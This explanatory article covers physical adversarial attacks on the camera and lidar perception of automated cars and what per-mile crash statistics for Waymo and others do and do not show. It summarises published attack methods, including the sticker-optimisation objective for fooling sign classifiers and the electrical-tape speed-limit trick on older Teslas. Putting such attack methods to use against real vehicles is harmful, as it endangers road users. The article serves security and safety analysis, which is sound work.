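# Physical attacks on the perception of automated cars, and what they mean for safety claims based on miles driven

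## What does a crash rate per mile measure, and what does an attack on perception do?

An automated car is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. The software relies on sensors, mostly cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses). The part of the software called perception turns the sensor signals into a description of the road, including lanes, pedestrians and stop signs. Perception sometimes makes mistakes, and since at least 2017 security researchers have shown that people can deliberately cause them with stickers on signs, marks and projected images on the road, or false laser echoes. Companies have begun to carry passengers in cars without drivers, and they support their safety claims by comparing the cars' crash rate, measured in crashes per million miles, with that of human drivers on comparable roads.

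The attack research and the crash statistics measure different quantities, so neither refutes the other.

### From sensor to steering

A camera records colour and brightness, which a car needs to read signs and traffic lights, but a single picture doesn't measure distance directly. Lidar sends out short laser pulses and times the echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. Many thousands of these measurements form a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves and produces a coarser outline, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog.

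The detector then takes in the sensor data and returns a list of objects with their positions. It is usually a neural network, a model with millions of adjustable numbers that its developers set by training it on labelled examples. Tracking links detections across successive frames, so that a cyclist who passes behind a lamp post stays on the list and a detection that appears in only one frame is left off. Planning estimates where the listed objects will go next and picks a path and a speed, and control converts these into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The car's movement then affects what the sensors record next.

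*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes small research cars that drive at one to two metres per second with one camera, which takes 30 pictures per second. The software keeps the lower half of each picture, where the road is, shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a neural network. The network returns two numbers, the coordinates of the point in the picture that the car should head for. A simple rule turns the horizontal coordinate into a steering angle and uses the vertical one to adjust the speed. The whole process has to finish within a tenth of a second, or the steering becomes unstable. If the network returns the wrong point, the controller will still steer quite accurately towards it. A commercial car has more sensors and many more processing stages, but its planning and control also depend on the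 output of perception.

A physical attack changes the scene before the camera captures it, so it does not require breaking into the car's computer, as altering the captured images or overwriting the steering commands would. When Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines onto the track, the steering deviated strongly while the processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal. The software was working as designed, but on images of an altered road. These cars had no defences and no second sensor to check the camera against, so one cannot assume the effect would be the same size on a robotaxi.

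*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in automated cars (the title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge"), starts from the observation that a weakness in one component does not necessarily make the whole vehicle vulnerable. A detector that misses a stop sign in one frame may find it in the next, and a lidar may register an obstacle that the camera missed. An attack can therefore be scored by model-level success, the share of images or frames in which the attacked recognition model errs, or by system-level success, the share of attempts in which the whole vehicle system does the wrong thing. *SoK* found a general lack of system-level tests in the literature and identified this as an especially critical gap, since attacks and defences that work on the model can have no effect on how the car behaves.

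### Level 2 and Level 4

It also matters whether a human is supposed to catch the error. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that most of the industry and its regulators use, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Two of these levels come up often below.

A Level 2 system provides driver assistance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, defines it in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) as a system that can steer while braking or accelerating under some circumstances, but the human "must remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". Tesla's Autopilot is an example. A Level 4 system is an automated driving system that does all the driving within set areas and conditions, and no human needs to stand ready to take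 over. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe the system of the robotaxi company Waymo as Level 4, with no human driver in the car or at a remote desk.

The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. It describes the role the design assigns to the human, whatever the human actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. At Level 2, the human is a second defence against an attack, though perhaps an inattentive one. Level 4 has no such human, and its designers usually compensate with more sensors and detailed maps.

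Attack success rates and crash rates often come from different kinds of car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign recognition in four vehicle models from brands that sell widely to the public. Waymo's crash rates come from a Level 4 fleet. A success rate from the first group can't simply be compared with a crash rate from the second.

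### Adversarial examples

Every recognition model gets some ordinary pictures wrong. Adversarial examples, by contrast, are inputs that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). In the usual laboratory version, the adversary starts from a natural picture $x$ and looks for an altered picture $x'$ that the model misclassifies and that satisfies $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the pictures and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Under one common choice of $D$, no single pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

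The search uses the same kind of calculation as training. In training, a developer computes how each of the network's internal numbers affects its error, then adjusts them all to reduce the error. An attacker leaves the network unchanged, computes how each pixel affects the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The simplest method makes one such adjustment. Stronger methods make many small ones, correcting the picture after each to keep the total change within the budget. The model can get the resulting picture wrong even though it handles nearly all similar pictures well, including the original picture with random noise of the same strength.

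Good average performance does not protect a perception model from attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversary can often reduce a model that beats humans on ordinary inputs to the accuracy of random guessing.

Outside the laboratory the attacker cannot set pixels. What the attacker can choose is the print on a sticker or the light that falls on a road, and the pattern has to keep working as the car approaches, from changing distances and angles and in whatever daylight there is. The research on such attacks has a small vocabulary:

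| Term | Meaning | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attack | A deliberate change to objects, light or signals around a car, made so that its perception errs | Someone puts a printed sticker on a stop sign |
| Hiding attack | An attack that makes a real object or sign go undetected | The car's detector returns no stop sign where one stands |
| Appearing attack | An attack that makes the system detect an object or sign that is not there | A roadside poster registers as a stop sign and the car brakes |
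| Spoofing | Feeding a sensor false signals | A lidar registers an attacker's laser pulses as echoes from an obstacle |
| White-box attack | An attack designed with full knowledge of the target model | A researcher computes the sticker from the parameters of the very network it is meant to fool |
| Black-box transfer attack | An attack designed on a model the attacker has, then used on a different, hidden one | A researcher computes the sticker on a public sign detector and tries it on a car whose software is secret |

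The terms combine. A sticker that hides a sign is a physical attack whether or not its maker had access to the car's model.

What an attack result proves depends on how much the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call full knowledge, the white-box case, a very strong assumption, but explain that it is used to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Carlini and colleagues add Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defender should never rely on the attacker not knowing how the defence works. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true. Car makers, however, keep their models closed, and Wang and colleagues regard transfer from a public model as the most realistic threat to cars on sale. A successful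 white-box attack therefore shows that the system can fail, and a successful transfer attack is evidence that an outsider could cause the failure.

### Two failure rates

The usual crash statistic for automated fleets is incidents per million miles (IPMM), the number of vehicles in crashes of a given severity divided by the miles driven in millions. Kusano and colleagues, for instance, give 0.41 IPMM for crashes with any reported injury over Waymo's first 7.14 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver, in the car or remote). That rate corresponds to three vehicles.

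Such a rate is an average over situations, and traffic does the weighting. Suppose that a car meets situation $i$ on average $p_i$ times per mile, and that it crashes with probability $f_i$ each time. Its crash rate per mile is then

$$R = \sum_i p_i f_i .$$

A common situation with a small chance of a crash can dominate the sum, while one in which the car always crashes adds almost nothing if it almost never comes up. This weighting is right for insurers and regulators who want to know how many people will get hurt in traffic as it is. Waymo publishes its rates with 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in the number of crashes within the same kind of traffic, but not for a different set of $p_i$.

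An attacker changes the $p_i$. Suppose a system can meet a billion equally likely situations and fails in exactly one of them. In ordinary driving its failure rate is one in a billion per situation, which is very low. If an attacker can find that situation and stage it, the system fails every time. The car is the same in both cases, and both figures are correct. The first is the average failure rate over the situations that occur in ordinary traffic, and the second is the failure probability in a situation the attacker has chosen.

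Ordinary testing is bad at telling a system that fails very rarely from one that never fails. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a tester who tries a million random cases on a system that fails once in a billion has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation (2018)* compared random testing with a targeted search, using learned agents in simulated driving and simulated walking. Reliably finding even one failure by random testing could take more effort than training the agent. The targeted search, which screened out harmless situations and concentrated on difficult ones, took far less. An attacker can use the same kind of search, at least with a good enough copy of the system.

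Carlini and colleagues also write the worst case as a formula. Let $f$ be the model, $y$ the right answer for input $x$, and $L$ a measure of how wrong the model's output is. The ordinary average is the expected value of $L(f(x), y)$ over natural inputs. The worst-case version is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' : D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right].$$

The worst case starts from the same natural inputs, but the adversary may replace each one with the most damaging nearby input within the budget. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the ordinary average. The worst case is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers run the best attack they have. The worst case is at least as bad as the result of a successful attack, but a better attack may still exist when one fails.

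The billion-situation example is deliberately extreme, and real attackers face a harder task than the one in it. They may not find the failure, or may find it on their own copy of the model but be unable to reproduce it on the car. They may stage it badly, or the rest of the vehicle may compensate for the error. They also need a reason to try, and Carlini and colleagues doubt, in a footnote, that anyone has much financial motive to harm self-driving cars. These factors affect how often attacks happen and how often they succeed. Both have to be measured, because they can't be inferred from a crash rate in traffic where attacks were absent or very rare.

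Safety claims seldom mention that a crash rate per mile weights situations by how often they occur in traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Its president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports his reasoning that humans can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. Those failures are common in ordinary traffic, so a crash rate per mile reflects them well. The same is not true of stickers designed to defeat a sign detector, most of which would not affect a human driver at all. If Harkey's finding covers only the situations that occurred in ordinary traffic, it may not hold on a road where somebody has placed such stickers.

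## How are crash rates estimated from miles, and what do the current figures show?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes the crash rates for those miles on its Safety Impact hub, a web page it updates as new federal crash reports come in, and compares them with the rates for human drivers, called the human benchmark. Each rate is just crashes divided by miles, but it is hard to decide which crashes to count and to estimate how often humans would have crashed on the same streets.

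A raw count of crashes is a poor measure of safety because the fleet keeps growing. Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the rate per million miles fell, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### From crash reports to a rate

The crash data come from reports to the federal regulator NHTSA. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies that run vehicles with automation above Level 1 on public roads to report their crashes. For Level 4 cars, this covers crashes in which the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain why these reports are hard to use for statistics. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and decide on recalls.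 At first the order covered any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot led to a crash report. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 moved the thresholds closer to those for police reports. Companies still don't have to report how far their cars drive, so crash rates can't be calculated from these reports alone.

Waymo sorts its own crash reports by severity. A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, is hurt at any point in the sequence, regardless of fault. To identify serious injuries, the company requests the police report and checks it for an incapacitating injury or a death. If the report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown", so the newest serious-injury counts may be slightly low. The main comparison excludes the many minor contacts. In 41% of the reported collisions with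 other vehicles or fixed objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour.

Crash rates here count crashed vehicles per million miles. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that divides the number of its own crashed cars by its own miles gets a rate comparable to the 3.3, and comparing it with the 1.9 would make its fleet look much worse than it was. Police data also leave out parked cars and cars that made no contact, so Waymo leaves them out too. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) gives the example of a collision between two of its own cars, one of which was in a valid parking space and so was not in traffic. The rule also excludes a Waymo that causes two other cars to collide but touches neither.

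To calculate the human benchmark, analysts divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways from both. They then make two corrections.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so each reported one stands for $1/0.68 \approx 1.47$ actual ones. Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes only, and nobody knows how well a national estimate fits San Francisco or Phoenix. Without it, the human injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 IPMM, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

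The second correction is for location. A robotaxi company drives where its customers are, often in dense districts where everyone crashes more. If $b_c$ is the human crash rate in map cell $c$, and $w_c$ is the share of the fleet's miles driven there, the adjusted benchmark is

$$B = \sum_c w_c\, b_c .$$

This has a large effect on the overall figure. After the adjustment, the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 IPMM in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the whole distance, so an error in its benchmark would affect the total. The adjustment does not account for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

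### The rates through June 2026

With these corrections, Waymo reports the following rates for all its cities together:

| Outcome | Waymo (IPMM) | Human benchmark (IPMM) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

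The first row rests on very few events. Waymo puts the difference at 55 crashes, which together with the percentage implies about 58 expected from human drivers and three that happened. Whether three is few enough to prove anything is a question for the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. It assumes that crashes occur independently and at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of exactly $k$ crashes in $N$ miles is then

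$$P(K = k) = \frac{(\lambda N)^k e^{-\lambda N}}{k!}.$$

An exact 95% interval contains every rate that fits the observed count reasonably well. A count this low or lower would have only a 2.5% chance at the interval's upper end, and a count this high or higher would have the same chance at its lower end. For three events, the interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 expected events. Dividing by 271.3 million miles gives 0.002 to 0.032 IPMM, and even the upper end is far below the human rate of 0.21. The same count over a shorter distance gives a much wider interval. The injury rate of 0.41 that Kusano and colleagues gave for the first 7.14 million miles was also based on three vehicles, and its interval runs from about 0.09 to 1.2. The current rate of 0.67 is well inside that interval, so the rise from 0.41 is not evidence that the cars have got worse.

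If nothing has happened at all, the formula becomes very simple. The probability of zero events is $e^{-\lambda N}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that still leaves a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record:

$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If an event has not occurred in $N$ miles, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about $3/N$. For 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.1 events per 100 million miles. It holds for any kind of event that has not occurred over that distance, provided future miles resemble past ones.

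The same rule can be used to interpret the 100% reductions in serious-injury crashes that Waymo reports in three places. In Los Angeles, zero events in 67.1 million miles give an upper bound of 0.045 IPMM against a benchmark of 0.15, which is strong evidence of a lower rate. In Austin, the upper bound is 0.14, only slightly below the benchmark of 0.17. In the Atlanta area, with 8.6 million miles, the upper bound is 0.35, above the benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers with the benchmark rate would have had a 15% chance of no serious-injury crashes over that distance, so the 100% reduction there is weak evidence.

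### How many miles a fatality claim needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that the rule of three requires a very large number of miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* describes their starting point as a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and a binomial model, which treats each mile as an independent trial. For events this rare the binomial and Poisson models agree, and the upper bound $3/N$ falls to the target after 275 million miles without a death.

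That only shows that the cars are no worse than humans. To show that they are better, the difference has to stand out from chance variation. Suppose the true rate is 20% below the human rate $F$. Over $N$ miles the fleet then has $0.8FN$ deaths on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8FN}$, and falls short of the human number by $0.2FN$. For 95% confidence the shortfall must be at least 1.645 standard deviations:

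$$0.2FN \geq 1.645\sqrt{0.8FN} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \geq \frac{54}{F} \approx 5 \text{ billion miles}.$$

Five billion miles is also the RAND figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites for a 20% improvement. The paper criticizes the bell-curve approximation behind such estimates as inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The inaccuracy matters most for large improvements, which can be detected after only a few crashes. For a 20% improvement, the formula gives more than 40 expected deaths, enough for the approximation to be adequate.

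Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years to cover such distances, so test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. In 2016, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions. Waymo has since driven about 200 times the 2016 record by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence needed to justify releasing the cars came after their release. Its total is now almost exactly 275 million miles, the lowest of the thresholds, which applies only if there are no deaths over that distance.

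Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a Level 4 vehicle in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. By late August 2026, however, there had been three involving Waymo cars, none considered the Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In one, a human driver ran into an empty Waymo standing in traffic. In another, a human driver hit a jaywalking pedestrian, whose body struck the side of an empty Waymo. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) describes the other crash, which happened on 14 September 2025. According to Waymo's federal filing, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road, where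 another car ran him over and drove off.

If all three crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles, the fleet's rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 1.1 per 100 million miles. The 95% interval, 0.2 to 3.2, includes rates well below and well above RAND's figure of 1.09 for human drivers. The fleet would have to reach about 710 million miles without a fourth fatal crash to bring the one-sided upper bound down to 1.09. The comparison is rough because RAND's figure is for deaths on all American roads, including freeways, while the fleet's is for cars involved in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets.

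Counting only the crashes that a Waymo caused would give a count of zero and an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, but the human benchmark would then also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to make a separate claim about deaths, so it includes them in "serious injury or worse".

### Comparisons by other methods and other authors

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, which broke crashes down by type and used the location-weighted benchmark that the hub now uses. In the hub's newer data, Waymo cars were in 15 injury crashes at intersections, against 404 predicted from the benchmark. Careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind, and the gap for front-to-rear collisions is much narrower, at 88 against 169. These collisions now make up nearly half of the fleet's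 injury crashes.

Peer review can check a method, but the authors worked for the company whose product they were assessing, whereas Teoh and colleagues did not. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those on private property, those with a human driving and those that weren't really crashes. They read the remaining narratives and kept the roughly 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation.

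The resulting rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Chance alone can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 64 crashes is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco the overall rate was only 35% lower, and in Austin, on a small sample, it was 4% higher. The IIHS benchmark covers whole urbanised areas and doesn't weight them by where the robotaxis drive, which probably understates their advantage in a dense city.

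Other features of the data point the other way. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, a summary of the study, that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, against 8% of the human ones. Crashes on slow streets are milder whoever is driving. Judging what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, though at least two of the study's three authors had to agree on each case. The IIHS took its mileage from Waymo because no other source exists, so although outsiders have now checked the crashes and built their own benchmark, they have not checked the miles.

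Crash rates can also be estimated from insurance claims, which don't depend on police reports. In a peer-reviewed study with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, zero claims over that distance is compatible with any rate up to about 0.8 per million miles, although Waymo describes the result as having "completely eliminated" such claims. A follow-up study over 25 million miles did find some bodily-injury claims, and put the reductions at 88% for property damage and 92% for bodily injury. Against a stricter benchmark of human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have fewer claims than older ones, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, so it is not independent of the company.

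Tesla publishes another kind of figure, the number of miles its customers drive per crash while using driver assistance, beside an average for American cars in general. Critics usually object that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software. A human is supervising, and crashes that the human prevents count in the software's favor. Drivers also tend to use such systems on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer on average than other cars on the road. Measuring in miles per crash also makes improvements hard to compare. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to a million reduces it by only a quarter, although both add 250,000 miles.

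Tesla's robotaxis would make a better comparison with Waymo's. Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes* describes crashes in Austin that both companies reported to NHTSA. But Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's competitors release little or no mileage data, so they restricted their comparison to Waymo. A low crash rate for Waymo is therefore no evidence about driverless cars in general. An Uber development vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, long before Uber had driven enough miles for any of these calculations.

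### Old software, new roads

Waymo's headline rates pool every software version since the service began. Recent versions dominate because the fleet drives far more than it used to. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles in total at the end of March, and the fleet added about 50 million in the next three months. Even so, the pooled rate changes slowly. If a faulty update had doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last 10 million miles, the overall figure would have moved from 0.67 to about 0.70. Waymo points out that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes for statistical analysis, and that it judges new releases before they go on the road by other means, such as simulation and a formal safety case.

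The rates also apply only to surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Events in 2026 showed how much this restriction matters.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had countermeasures in place. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between the cones that closed off a lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

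Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. It started installing new software on 16 June, and NHTSA received the first version of the recall report the next day. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 a day later. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis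 from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions". Waymo then took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too. They still serve surface streets, and the California ban remains until the company shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem.

The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes and the finding of an imminent hazard can both be true. In the formula for the crash rate, $R = \sum_i p_i f_i$, freeway closures have a frequency $p_i$ of zero on surface streets, so the surface-street rate contains no information about how the cars handle them. Experience with roadworks elsewhere did not carry over either, although Waymo told Fox Business (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*) that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000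 times a day. A freeway crash rate might not have given a warning either. According to Waymo, the November encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would have added miles to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. The DMV acted on how the cars behaved around workers, without waiting for a crash.

Rare situations also arise on surface streets. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists earlier recalls over flooded roads, stopped school buses, gates and utility poles. Each recall concerned a specific weakness, while the fleet's average crash rate was good throughout.

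The construction-zone events also cast doubt on an assumption behind the confidence intervals. The Poisson model treats events as independent, which is reasonable for thousands of human drivers who make their own mistakes. But Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one misreads a scene, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. Five cars did so on one day in Phoenix, seven in a day around San Francisco and three on Route 101. If these had been crashes, they would have been clustered, and an interval that assumes independence would have been too narrow. This hardly matters for the crashes counted so far, since most involve a single Waymo and another road user's unrelated behaviour, but it would matter a great deal for any cause that stays in one place and affects every car that drives past.

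## Can stickers and printed signs fool the cameras of cars on sale?

The best-known attack on a car's camera uses a few black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a neural network classify it as a speed limit sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues worked out how to design such stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), and filmed the altered sign from a moving car. The network that misclassified the sign was the researchers' own and didn't control the car. In later tests on production cars, stickers meant to hide a sign have mostly failed, while posters meant to pass for a sign have been much more effective.

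### Designing a sticker

Since a sticker has to keep working as the car approaches, Eykholt and colleagues searched for a single change to the sign, $\delta$, that does well across many pictures at once:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\; \lambda \lVert M \cdot \delta \rVert \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X}\Big[\, J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

The last term measures how well the attack works. $J$ is small when the network $f$ gives the wrong label $y^*$ that the attacker has chosen, here a speed limit. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures $x_i$ of the sign at different distances, at different angles and in different light. The team photographed some of these and made others by cropping, brightening or distorting pictures in software. $T_i$ turns and shrinks the pattern to match the sign in each picture. A pattern that works only from straight ahead gives a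 high average, so the search moves away from it.

The mask $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros that confines the change to certain parts of the sign, since an attacker can't repaint the trees behind it. The team also shaped the mask so that the result would pass for graffiti. The first term penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce accurately. For each colour in the pattern, its distances from all the colours the printer can produce are multiplied together, so the product is zero if the colour matches a printable one. The NPS is the sum of these products.

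The researchers tested the method on two networks, one trained on 17 common American signs and the other on German signs with American stop signs swapped in. The networks correctly classified 91% and 95.7% of ordinary test pictures, respectively. In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For the drive-by tests, they fixed a phone to a car, drove straight toward the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and checked every tenth frame. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network read the unaltered sign correctly and gave the altered sign the specific wrong label they had chosen.

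| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size printed sign with faint changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers like abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers like graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers like abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed five times, all at 10 feet or less, and in four of those cases the network correctly classified the sign as a stop sign. A per-frame success rate hides this pattern, which matters for a car that takes its last images of the sign from close by.

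These are white-box results, and the team cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With a partly random crop, the abstract stickers still made the networks err in 90% and 100% of cases, but the rate for the chosen wrong label fell to 70% and 60%. The networks in these tests were classifiers, which only label a picture that is already cropped, whereas a car's detector must first find the sign in the whole picture.

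This difference led to a dispute in 2017. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested altered road signs on detectors and concluded that the attacks didn't carry over to realistic viewing conditions. When the sticker results appeared, the same group tested the stickers too, using data that Eykholt's team shared, and published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues replied that their paper covered only attacks on classifiers, and that an improved version of their method now worked on YOLO, a widely used detector, without any cropping.

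The word "currently" in the title was needed, because by December three of the four sceptics had built an attack of their own. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) called it the first to fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a paper on a rival attack, sums up the episode by remarking that attacks that work digitally often do not work physically. Both sides had a point, because stickers could defeat a detector if they were designed for one, while those designed for a classifier did not.

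### A strip of tape and a Tesla

In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that they had made a production car speed up. They first reproduced the stop-sign work on their own classifier, using a webcam. Cars at the time did not brake for stop signs, so the researchers turned to speed limits, which some cars did use.

Their stickers also worked almost at once on two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X, whose Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed, and ended up with one short piece of black tape on the first digit. The camera still read 85. The tape was hardly an adversarial example in the technical sense, because placing it required no optimisation and it worked by making the 3 look more like an 8. Even so, many people who saw the sign didn't notice the change.

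The two Teslas had a function that could set the cruise control's target speed to the recognised limit. When the tester double-tapped the lever to switch on cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85, and the tester braked long before it reached that speed. A driver on the road would have had the same chance to brake, and would also have seen 85 on the display.

The weakness was in one generation of equipment. According to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*, Tesla stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. McAfee also tried a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but described this testing as very limited. Neither Tesla nor Mobileye had told McAfee of any plan to fix the older cars. In Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, Steve Povolny, who led the research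 group, said his team was not claiming that attackers were about to drive cars off the road.

Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes a company's reply that automated cars will not rely on sensing alone, because maps and other data will back up the camera. That is a reasonable defence for a car that has such a map and trusts it over the camera, but it does little for drivers of the cars that McAfee tested. In the same article, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings argued that the problem came with the kind of software that all these systems use and was not limited to Tesla or Mobileye.

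### Four cars on a rooftop

If Cummings was right, attacks from the research literature should also work on other makes. Wang and colleagues tested this in what they describe as the first large-scale measurement on production cars. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, which they call C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't reveal which four they used.

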